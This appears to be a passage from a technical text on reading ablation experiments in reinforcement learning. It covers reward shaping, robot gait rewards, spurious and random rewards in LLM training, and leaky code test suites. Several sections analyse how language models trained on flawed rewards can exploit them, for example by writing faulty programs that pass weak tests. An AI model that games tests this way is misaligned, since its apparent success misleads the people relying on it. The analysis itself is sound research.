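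The way Xie removed the rewards mattered even for the true rule. In a separate set of simulated participants, replacing the rewards with another participant's raised the rule's loss by 2.060, while replacing them with a constant 50 raised it by 1.043. For one of the neural networks, a small Transformer, deleting the rewards from the input raised the loss by 0.220 when the participants' choices depended on rewards and by 0.257 when they did not. Deletion shifted the remaining inputs to unfamiliar positions, which could raise the loss whether or not the rewards were informative. Xie recommends first running the planned ablation on a simulated decision-maker whose use of the input is known, and checking that the predictor responds as the simulation does.

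## What does removing a reward term show?

Designers usually build a reward as a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. They ablate term i by setting wᵢ to zero and training new agents. If the new agents behave differently, the term affected training, but it could have done so in several ways.

The term may have changed which policy is best. For example, if the reward penalizes energy use, the policy with the highest return uses little energy, and without the penalty the best policy may be quite different. A term can also change what the agent explores and learns during training, perhaps by drawing it towards places it would otherwise rarely visit, even if the best policy is the same with or without the term. Finally, a term can change the size of the learning signal. Most algorithms adjust the network more when returns are further from the predicted values, so removing a large term also changes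 the size of the updates. The learning signal can alter behaviour even when the reward is random.

Removing a reward term can change both which policy is best and how the agent learns, and an ablation measures the combined effect. People who say that a robot shuffles "to save energy" assume that the energy term changed which policy is best, which needs separate evidence.

### Two routes to a goal

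A reward term can change the best policy. For example, an agent receives 10 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for every step and loses p = 5 for crossing a wet tile. The short route has 3 steps and one wet tile, and the dry route has 6 steps. Without discounting, the full reward is 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 for the short route and 10 − 6 = 4 for the dry route.

| Reward | Short route | Dry route | Better route |
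|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 4 | Dry |
| Wet-tile cost removed | 7 | 4 | Short |
| Step cost removed | 5 | 10 | Dry |
| Wet-tile cost lowered to 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Step cost raised to 2 | −1 | −2 | Short |

Removing the wet-tile cost flips the choice, so that cost explains why the agent takes the long way round. Removing the step cost doesn't flip it, and an experimenter might conclude that the step cost has no influence on the route. In fact it favours the short route, but the wet-tile cost outweighs it. If each step costs c, the dry route is better when

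10 − 6c > 10 − 3c − p, that is, when p > 3c

The reward for the goal cancels out. With c = 1, the switch happens at p = 3, and with p = 5, it happens at c = 5/3.

Deleting a reward term tests only one value of its weight, zero, and lowering the step cost to zero cannot change the agent's choice of route. Raising and lowering the weight by degrees shows which route the term favors and how close the full agent is to switching. It also tests whether the return explains the choice. If trained agents still took the dry route at p = 2, the return could not explain it, and a likely reason would be that they had never properly learned the short route.

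Trained agents may not switch so sharply, because many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied. If this bonus is τ times the entropy of the choice (a measure of how evenly it is spread), the best probability of taking the dry route is

P(dry) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − 3c)/τ))

With τ = 1, the agent takes the dry route at a rate of 0.88 under the full reward, 0.05 without the wet-tile cost and 0.99 without the step cost. Removing the step cost changes this rate but not the preferred route, so the rate shows an influence that the preferred route alone does not. The rate also depends on the scale of the reward. Halving every reward, with τ unchanged, lowers the rate from 0.88 to 0.73, even though multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022).

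### A term that leaves the best policy alone

Some reward terms can affect learning without changing which policies are optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a whole family of them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the potential of each intermediate state comes in once with a plus and once with a minus, so almost everything cancels:

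Σ_t γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state does not depend on the policy. In an endless episode with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term with s_T vanishes, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount. In episodes that end, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Otherwise the shaping could make one ending more attractive than another.

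In the maze with the wet tile, let Φ be the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and let the start be 3 units from the goal. Shaping then adds 0 − (−3) = 3 to the return of each route, giving 5 for the short route and 7 for the dry one, so the dry route is still better by 2. Even the agent with the entropy bonus would keep its rate of 0.88, because shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general proof.

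A cruder bonus could ruin the task. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal and deducts nothing for steps away from it. One step back and one forward bring a bonus of 3 and step penalties totalling 2, so the agent does best by moving back and forth forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to terms without the potential form. With that form, single moves in a loop may still earn a bonus, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no policy can raise its total return by looping.

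*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse of the theorem, that any added term without the potential form may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Such a term does not have to change the best policy in every environment. The step cost lacks the potential form, but the dry route was still better after it was removed.

Removing a potential-based term can change the course of learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora considered algorithms that learn Q-values, the estimates of return used in deep Q-learning. He proved that a learner with the shaping term makes the same updates as one without the term that starts from Q-values based on the potential. For these algorithms, ablating the term therefore amounts to changing the agent's initial Q-values. Poor initial values may not matter after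 enough training, but if training is short, the ablated agent may still be wandering at the end or may have settled on the first route that worked.

For terms without the potential form, an experimenter can get some idea of which explanation applies by scoring both finished agents on the reward that remains after the ablation. When the wet-tile cost is removed, an ablated agent on the short route scores 7 and the full agent on the dry route scores 4, which fits a change in which policy is best. If the shaping term is removed instead and the ablated agent ends up on the short route, it scores 2 on the remaining reward, while the full agent scores 4. The ablated agent has missed a policy that scores higher on the reward it was trained on, so the difference lies in learning.

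### Why a robot trots

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, applied a reward ablation to a question about behaviour: why a four-legged robot places its feet in a particular order. They trained a model of the Unitree A1 robot in simulation with this reward at each step:

r = r_forward + 0.04 · r_energy + r_alive

r_forward = −20|v_x − v_target| − v_y² − ω²

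r_energy = −τ·q̇

r_alive = 20 · v_target

Here v_x and v_y are the forward and sideways speeds and ω is the rate of turning. Multiplying the torques τ of the twelve joints by their speeds q̇ gives mechanical power. Nothing in the formula refers to a gait. Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds and compared each policy's energy use with that of a conventional controller whose foot sequence they fixed by hand.

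| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre | Energy per metre, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, airborne for about half the cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The real robot showed the same foot sequences. When the researchers trained without the energy term, all the policies tapped the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out real motors. The researchers show the foot contacts of three of these policies. In one case, the simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds.

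The ablation is good evidence that the energy term kept these robots from tapping. It doesn't show that tapping is the best policy without the term, because a trot at the same speed would earn as much from r_forward and r_alive. Removing the energy term took away the reason to avoid tapping, but something else in the training setup must explain why the robots tapped instead of, say, hopping.

The term that made this difference was small. If the energy figures are in joules, the walking robot used about 11 watts, which reduced its reward by 0.43 per step, compared with a survival bonus of 7.5. A speed error of about 0.02 m/s would have reduced the reward by as much. A small term can determine the gait if the larger terms differ little between gaits, so a term's size is a poor guide to its influence.

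The formula also predicts the effect of removing the survival bonus. Without it, even perfect walking would earn slightly less than zero per step because of the energy cost, so the best policy would be to fall at once and end the episode. With the bonus, a robot that stands still breaks even, since 20 · v_target cancels the penalty for not moving. The robots did learn to stand still first, at around epoch 500 of 15,000, and only then to walk. An experimenter who removed the bonus and saw robots collapse might think that the bonus helps them balance, when its main role is to make it worth staying upright.

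Two further results show that the energy term alone does not produce natural gaits. Fu and colleagues kept the term but trained on flat ground instead of slightly bumpy ground, and all ten training trials ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. They also tried to train one policy for all speeds from scratch. It learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds, where bouncing uses less energy. To get all three gaits, they first had the new policy imitate the three single-speed policies, then phased out the imitation and finished training with the reward alone. Whether the robot learned to bounce at high speed therefore depended on how training began as well as on the energy term.

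Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, also wanted a single policy for all speeds. They found training with Fu and colleagues' reward unstable across speeds, partly because the size of its energy term varies so much with speed. Their own energy term relates power to the robot's speed:

R = (R_motion + α · R_energy) · exp(−R_aux)

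R_aux includes penalties for collisions and high-frequency joint movements. Liang and colleagues varied α, the weight on the energy term, which makes their study a graded ablation. With α = 0, the robot bounced at every speed. At 0.5, it still used much more energy per metre than at 1.0. At 1.0, it walked at low speeds, trotted at medium speeds, and added a moment of flight to the trot at high speeds. At 1.5, it stopped when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s. Comparing only 0 with 1.0 would have suggested that a stronger energy term is always better for efficient movement.

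Without an energy term, Fu and colleagues' robots tapped, whereas Liang and colleagues' robot bounced. R_aux probably explains much of the difference, since it still penalised rapid joint movements after the energy term was removed, though the robots and training methods also differed. Liang and colleagues also report that their energy term was not enough without R_aux.

Papers use "energy term" for different quantities. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to climb stairs with a similar reward, plus penalties for jerky feet, dragging and collisions that could damage it. They penalised the absolute value of total power so that the policy could not earn reward by exploiting errors in the contact simulation. Fu and colleagues' formula rewards the robot when its joints together absorb more power than they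 supply. Liang and colleagues take each joint's absolute power and add the results. If one joint supplies 10 watts and another absorbs 10, their formula gives 20 watts and the other two give zero. A finding about removing one of these terms may not hold for the others.

### Five rewards for a search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, reports ablations of a reward for a language model. The model has 4 billion parameters and answers questions by searching a text collection. Verma trained it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check computes the reward. The main term here is F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The other terms are a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved passages and penalties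 for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. With A as the weighted sum of these four extra terms, Verma's two main designs are

linear: R = F1 + A

gated: R = F1 + g·A, where g = F1 · σ(F1)

σ is the logistic function, which makes g equal to 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one.

Verma introduced the gate after accuracy fell in a run with the linear reward. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions dropped from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score was about 0.50. This can happen because the linear formula can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. A wrong answer with A = 0.5 earns 0.5, while a correct one with A = −0.6 earns 0.4. With the gate, they earn 0 and 0.56. Verma writes that the model had learned to "search a lot", but his table shows about one query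 per question at step 1,000, which is also what one would expect from a formula that penalizes searches.

He then ablated parts of the gated design:

| Change to the reward | Reported outcome | Verma's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All four extra terms removed (F1 only) | Collapse and excessive searching; run stopped at about step 600 | Strong |
| Gate removed (linear sum) | Survives, but is worse or declines | Strong |
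| Gate held constant | Worst of the structural variants | Strong |
| Grounding bonus removed | Ran out of memory at about step 618; bonus "appears essential" | Moderate |
| Penalty on searches removed | Paused at about step 250 | Weak or pending |
| Penalty on repeated searches removed | Not yet run | Pending |

A further variant, also rated strong, removed a method of controlling exploration and left the reward alone.

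Verma states openly which runs are unfinished, but the "strong" ratings are hard to justify. The ablation tables give no number of seeds for any variant. Elsewhere in the book he sets a demanding standard for such comparisons:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · 2σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds per variant, Δ the difference to detect and σ the standard deviation between seeds, which he puts at about 0.05. The z-values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points then requires 16 seeds per variant. With one seed per variant, the difference would have to be about 20 points. A complete collapse might be that large, but "survives but worse" could easily describe a smaller difference.

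Collapse also varies from run to run. If a third of runs collapsed whatever the reward, a single pair of runs would show a collapse only in the ablated one 22% of the time (1/3 × 2/3). The book reports both outcomes for the linear reward. An earlier run with it collapsed at about step 1,302, and another collapsed at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the maximum length, but as an ablation it "survives". The runs may have differed in other settings, but one rating of "strong" can hardly cover both outcomes.

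Three of the ablations may also differ only in the strength of the extra terms. If "constant gate" means that g is a fixed number k, the reward is F1 + kA, with k = 0 for F1 alone and k = 1 for the linear sum. Verma concludes from the constant gate's poor result that the timing of the extra terms matters more than their strength, but on this reading the three variants don't differ in timing. If k was between 0 and 1, it is odd that the middle variant did worst, and chance or an unreported difference between the runs could explain it. Training at several values of k, with several seeds each, would test his claim that the fault lies in the linear form and not in the weights. If A could vary by only 0.05, for example, the agent would gain very little by giving up a correct answer to increase it.

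Verma argues that training with F1 alone collapses because a single reward gives the model one direction in which to improve, and learning stops when this is exhausted, whereas several terms are unlikely to be exhausted at the same time. The training method makes part of this plausible. It compares a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are perfect, F1 alone gives them equal scores and the model learns nothing from them. The gated reward still scores an answer that took two searches differently from one that took six. But if all the answers are completely wrong, the gate is closed, every reward is zero, and the extra terms provide no signal either.

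The excessive searching may have a simpler explanation, as with the tapping robots. When F1 is the only reward, extra searches carry no penalty, so nothing discourages them. Verma attributes the behaviour mainly to the missing penalty on searches, but this ablation removed four terms at once, and the penalty on repeated searches would also have discouraged it. The two unfinished ablations could separate these explanations. He also suggests using the results as a table for diagnosing faulty agents, in which excessive searching indicates a missing search penalty. That diagnosis could be wrong, because an agent trained with the full gated reward might also search excessively. The gate cancels the search penalty when an answer is completely wrong, so a model that searches twenty times before giving such an answer is not penalised for the searches.

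## Why can performance rise when the reward is random or wrong?

Setting a reward to zero removes both its information and the changes it makes to the network. An experimenter can separate the two by replacing the reward with coin tosses, which carry no information about the agent's answers but still change the network. If the agent improves anyway, the improvement cannot have come from information in the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models that learn mathematics by RLVR. One model gained about three quarters as much from coin tosses as from correct marking.

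### From a group of answers to an update

In its plainest form, RLVR pays 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. Shao and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that, like the method in Verma's experiments, compares a group of answers to the same question. Answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

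If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move on the strength of one batch of answers. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, the algorithm maximises

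min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a rewarded answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a penalised answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping only matters if the model is updated several times from the same batch of answers. In these experiments it was updated eight times per batch, because it wrote 1,024 answers at a time and each update used 128 of them.

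### Five rewards for one model

The main subject was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had specialised in mathematics. Before RLVR it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Shao and colleagues trained it on other problems for 300 steps under each of these rewards:

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
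| Ground truth | It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | It matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a non-empty box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The model rewarded for matching incorrect labels also trained on a different and probably harder set of questions. To get labels that were wrong but plausible, the researchers kept only the training questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong.

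Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001 raised performance by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of the groups of 16 answers contain any reward, or about one question in each batch of 64. In such a group, the rewarded answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26. At a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and the model did not change.

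General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved under most of the uninformative rewards, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse. OLMo improved substantially only with the ground truth. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and also found that random and wrong-label rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score but barely changed a Llama model's score or lowered it.

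### What the coin tosses rule out

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 29 points when trained with correct marking, and most of that gain also appears when coin tosses decide the reward. Without this control, a researcher might have wrongly concluded from the gain alone that the model had learned from the information about which answers were right.

The 7.7-point difference between the gains from the ground-truth and random rewards does not necessarily measure what correct marking teaches, because subtracting one gain from the other assumes that the effects add up. Two kinds of training can reach similar scores in different ways, and the model's behaviour suggests that these two did. Under the random reward, the share of answers containing Python code rose from 65.0% to as much as 95.6%. Under the ground-truth reward, it also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary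 language.

The coin-toss reward also differs from the true reward in more than the information it carries. When the model answers a question correctly 16 times out of 16, the true reward produces no update, but coin tosses still do. A closer control would shuffle the true rewards among the answers to each question. This would keep the number of rewarded answers the same and remove only the link between reward and correctness.

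The control's result applies only to the model it was run on. OLMo's score hardly changed under the uninformative rewards, so a gain from ground-truth rewards is much better evidence in its case that the reward's content mattered.

### Writing code that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues looked for habits that training might have made more frequent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote a Python program as part of its solution and then wrote down what the program would print, although it had no means of running code. Before training, it was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (The paper also prints 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

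If training had changed only how often the model wrote code, and both accuracies had stayed the same, the expected score at 95.6% code would be

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5

That is a gain of about 10 points, roughly half the gain from the random reward. The calculation is crude because the model may have been choosing code for the problems that suit code. Shao and colleagues also divided the gain by question, averaging over the rewards. Questions on which the model switched from language to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain, and questions on which it used language both times accounted for another 21.4%.

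Their interventions give better evidence than these correlations. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in over 99% of its answers, and its accuracy rose at least as much as it had with the opening sentence. Writing more code is therefore enough to produce much of the gain in this model.

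To test whether the rise in code use was necessary, the researchers changed some of the rewards so that any answer containing "python" earned nothing. The format reward then stopped helping. The incorrect-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, but less of its gain on harder tests, so the model must have had other ways to improve. One may be to repeat itself less, since a reward that only penalised repetition also raised its score. The ban has two limits as a test. It discourages code instead of holding its use at the original 65%, and it can't be used with the random reward, because a reward that is always zero for code is no longer random.

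The ban on code helped models that wrote code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98% of its answers, and 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language. Its score fell when it was trained with the format reward or the incorrect-label reward alone. With the ban added, it gained 8.9 points under the format reward and 5.5 under the incorrect-label reward.

### The same gain from placeholder text

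A low starting score can make any training look effective. Shao and colleagues measured their gains from 49.4%, the model's score with its default prompt. Before any training, two other evaluation prompts gave 61.6% and 63.2%, and a passage of "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, gave 68.8%. The filler text therefore raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

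Better formatting can explain only a small part of the rise in accuracy. The share of answers that the marking program could read rose from 78.9% with the default prompt to 84.1% with the filler text, a much smaller increase than the one in accuracy. Another prompt made 93.1% of answers readable but led to lower accuracy than the filler text.

Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping for a conversation, substantially lowered the accuracy of Qwen models before reinforcement learning. Without the template, the models' starting accuracy was high enough that much of the apparent gain from training looked like a recovery of what the template had removed. In an online critique of such claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu say a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. This second control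 is worth running alongside the coin tosses because it measures how much of the gain was available without changing the network.

### Questions the model had met before

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have memorized the answers before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of newer problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems.

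The pattern of gains is consistent with the model having memorized some test problems. AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, sets new questions each year. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model did. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and incorrect-label rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, the rewards other than ground truth changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With 30 questions a year, differences of a point or two mean little, but the difference in gains between the two years is larger than that.

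Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen before. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is the main reason for the earlier gains.

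However, the problems in the new test also differ in kind from those in MATH-500. Long arithmetic leaves little choice of method, so a habit that helps with word problems might not help here, even if the model had never seen those word problems. A better test would use new problems of the same kind as the old ones. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. When they retold a question as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised how to treat certain kinds of question as well as some of the answers.

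*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorisation inside the network and proposes a mechanism by which random rewards activate it. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The model could also go from wrong to right because it had started writing code or stopped repeating itself, so this selection assumes part of what the analysis is meant to show.

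### Does clipping supply a direction?

Habits and memory explain why pushing the model in a certain direction would raise its score, but not why random rewards would push the model in any direction. When most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, most of the penalised answers are right too, so the rewards don't favour right answers. The average advantage of every answer is zero, so without clipping the average update is also zero.

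Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping stops the effects of random rewards from cancelling out. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote the answers, random rewards can no longer push it up but can still push it down, so on average it moves back. For a token with a probability of 0.02, this happens above 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the threshold would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1. Common tokens can therefore rise freely while rare ones are held down, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

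Three experiments tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by removing it. One switched clipping off in the code. The other two changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update from each set of answers, which leaves nothing to clip. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping but produced no consistent gain without it. However, changing the batch sizes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could by itself explain the lack of improvement. Switching clipping off in the code avoids this confound, but those results varied enormously between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy.

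Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction was too weak to explain the gains.

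The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only sizes. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update has no consistent direction and largely cancels over time, whereas a small correction that always favours common tokens would accumulate. If successive pushes were independent, a steady correction one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17², or 290, updates, and training for 300 steps involves 2,400. In the runs, both groups saw models improve without clipping, so a gain does not require it. Whether clipping makes a gain more likely remains in dispute. The original version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, while the abstract of Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

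Chen and colleagues found that clipping had a clearer effect on the entropy of the model's choices, which fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. In a simple case with two options and no clipping, their formula predicts that random rewards raise entropy if the more likely option has a probability above 0.824, and lower it otherwise. Accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so greater certainty (lower entropy) cannot be the general cause of the gains. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving.

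Chen and colleagues also saw gains outside the Qwen-Math models. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, before its training broke down at around step 150. They take this as evidence that contamination does not explain the gains. But they also report that the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, which greatly weakens the argument.

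Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random marking. If n of G answers are correct, they calculate the expected loss of advantage for the correct answers as

n(G − n) / G

For G = 16, the loss n(G − n)/G is 4 when half of the answers are correct and 0.94 when 15 are. This loss equals the whole advantage that the correct answers would have received under true marking, because coin tosses remove all of it on average, whether the model is strong or weak. A strong model loses less only because its correct answers would have received less total advantage. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 4 correct answers out of 16 loses as much as one with 12. The same analysis gives a smaller variance when nearly all the answers are correct, which may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but it does not explain why their average accuracy should rise.

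There is therefore good evidence that the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from abilities and memories it had before RLVR, but much weaker evidence about how random rewards brought them out. The incorrect-label reward does not need the same explanation because it carries some useful information. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, and the model earns the reward only if the checker can read its answer.

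### Paying for programs that only pass the tests

Rewards are also wrong in ordinary practice. When a model learns to program, its reward usually depends on whether its code passes a test suite, and a weak suite passes some faulty programs. Random errors in the reward tend to average out over training, but the same faulty program passes every time, so the model is repeatedly rewarded for the same mistake.

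Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how this affects a model. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP collection. In the leaky arm, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed the task's roughly three original tests. In the hardened arm, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both arms ran for 400 steps with the same tasks, the same 5 seeds and all other settings equal. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and compared the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on, using the larger kind of test suite for both arms.

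The models from the hardened arm did better by 0.20 percentage points. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. If they don't, the gap might be tiny or the experiment might be too small to detect it. Zhang instead used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin chosen beforehand as large enough to matter. He set the margin at 1.5 points, and the upper 95% confidence bound on the gap was 0.75, so he could conclude that the leaky tests lowered performance by less than the margin, but not that they had no negative effect. He says that five seeds are too few to reliably detect a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

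The margin of 1.5 points looks generous compared with the gain from training. Both arms gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others, or about 2 points overall. A 1.5-point loss would be roughly three quarters of that gain, and even the bound of 0.75 is more than a third of it.

The experiment also had no arm with random rewards. If random rewards would have produced the same 2-point gain, as they might in a Qwen model, then the choice of tests could hardly have made a difference, and the small gap would be weak evidence of how much harm leaky tests can do. The result would be considerably more informative if a random-reward arm had gained nothing.

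### Selecting errors or learning them

A model might exploit a leaky test suite by learning which faulty programs pass and writing more of them, or the suite might only pass errors that the model was already making. False positives should make up a growing share of the rewarded answers in the first case, while their share should stay at its usual level in the second.

Zhang planned two analyses in advance. For the first, he sampled 16 programs per task from the original model before training and recorded what fraction of those passing the original tests were false positives, meaning they failed the larger suite. This fraction predicted well on which tasks false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where he had found false positives before training, they made up 45.9% of rewarded answers, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In the second analysis,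 the overall share of false positives among rewarded answers did not clearly grow during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last.

Other evidence is exploratory, because Zhang chose or refined the analysis after seeing data. He examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the leaky arm and judged the code to be wrong in 47.57% of them, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. He attributed most of the rest to faults in the larger test suite, such as tests that reject correct programs or use invalid inputs. The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as he recognised more of these faults, so it depends heavily on the rules for judging. In two further model families, the estimates were 45.37% and 62.78%. It is safer to conclude that a large share of the false positives were real errors than to rely on an exact percentage.

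Zhang also sampled the untrained models again on the 11 most persistent kinds of error. Among programs that passed only the original tests, the untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models for 9 of the 11. This favours selection, because the errors appeared without training.

GRPO's formula helps to explain why false positives' share of passing programs stayed flat. Suppose that a group of 8 answers contains 3 correct programs, 2 false positives and 3 failures. All five passing programs get an advantage of 0.77, so the update favours false positives over failures but not over correct programs. The number of false positives can therefore grow while their share of passes stays constant. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% and false positives remain 15% of passes, they rise from 7.5% to 9% of all answers. In 11.9% of the groups with at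 least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so the update rewarded only wrong answers. The model therefore had an opportunity to learn the exploit, even though Zhang detected no growth in the false positives' share.

Zhang ran the two other families for 800 steps, in case 400 were too few for growth to appear, and again found none. The runs used three seeds per arm and a criterion for growth fixed beforehand. The test was sensitive enough to make the lack of growth convincing for one family, but it would probably have missed a rise of four points in the other.

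Another exploratory finding reversed between model families, which shows why it matters to distinguish such findings from planned results. On unseen tasks whose original tests were leaky, the first model did 1.60 points worse after leaky training than after hardened training, as one might expect if leaky training did harm. In the second family, it was 1.39 points better after leaky training.

The experiment used only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and one main benchmark. Larger models may find exploits that these could not. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhang discloses that language models wrote and ran the code and drafted the text, while he approved the design and made the final judgements.

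The arms also differ in more than leakiness. On 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks, the two suites have no test in common, so the hardened arm replaced the original tests instead of adding to them. This changed which inputs the programs had to handle and how many tests they had to pass. Across the hardened runs, 1.4% of the rewards went to programs that passed the larger suite but failed the original one. To isolate the leaks, an experimenter could require programs in the hardened arm to pass both suites. Every program that earned a reward there would then also earn one in the leaky arm, and the arms would differ only in the extra programs that the leaky tests let through.

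## What do auxiliary losses and architectural components contribute?

Designers can change what an agent learns without touching the task or the reward. One way is to add auxiliary losses, which give the network something else to learn at the same time:

L = L_RL + Σ_k λ_k L_k

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_k is an auxiliary loss, such as the error in predicting the next reward, and λ_k is its weight. The network usually has an encoder, which turns each observation into a list of numbers called the representation, and several heads, small output networks that read the representation. One head produces the policy or the Q-values, and each auxiliary task has a head of its own. Training moves the encoder's weights θ against the gradient

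∇_θ L_RL + Σ_k λ_k ∇_θ L_k

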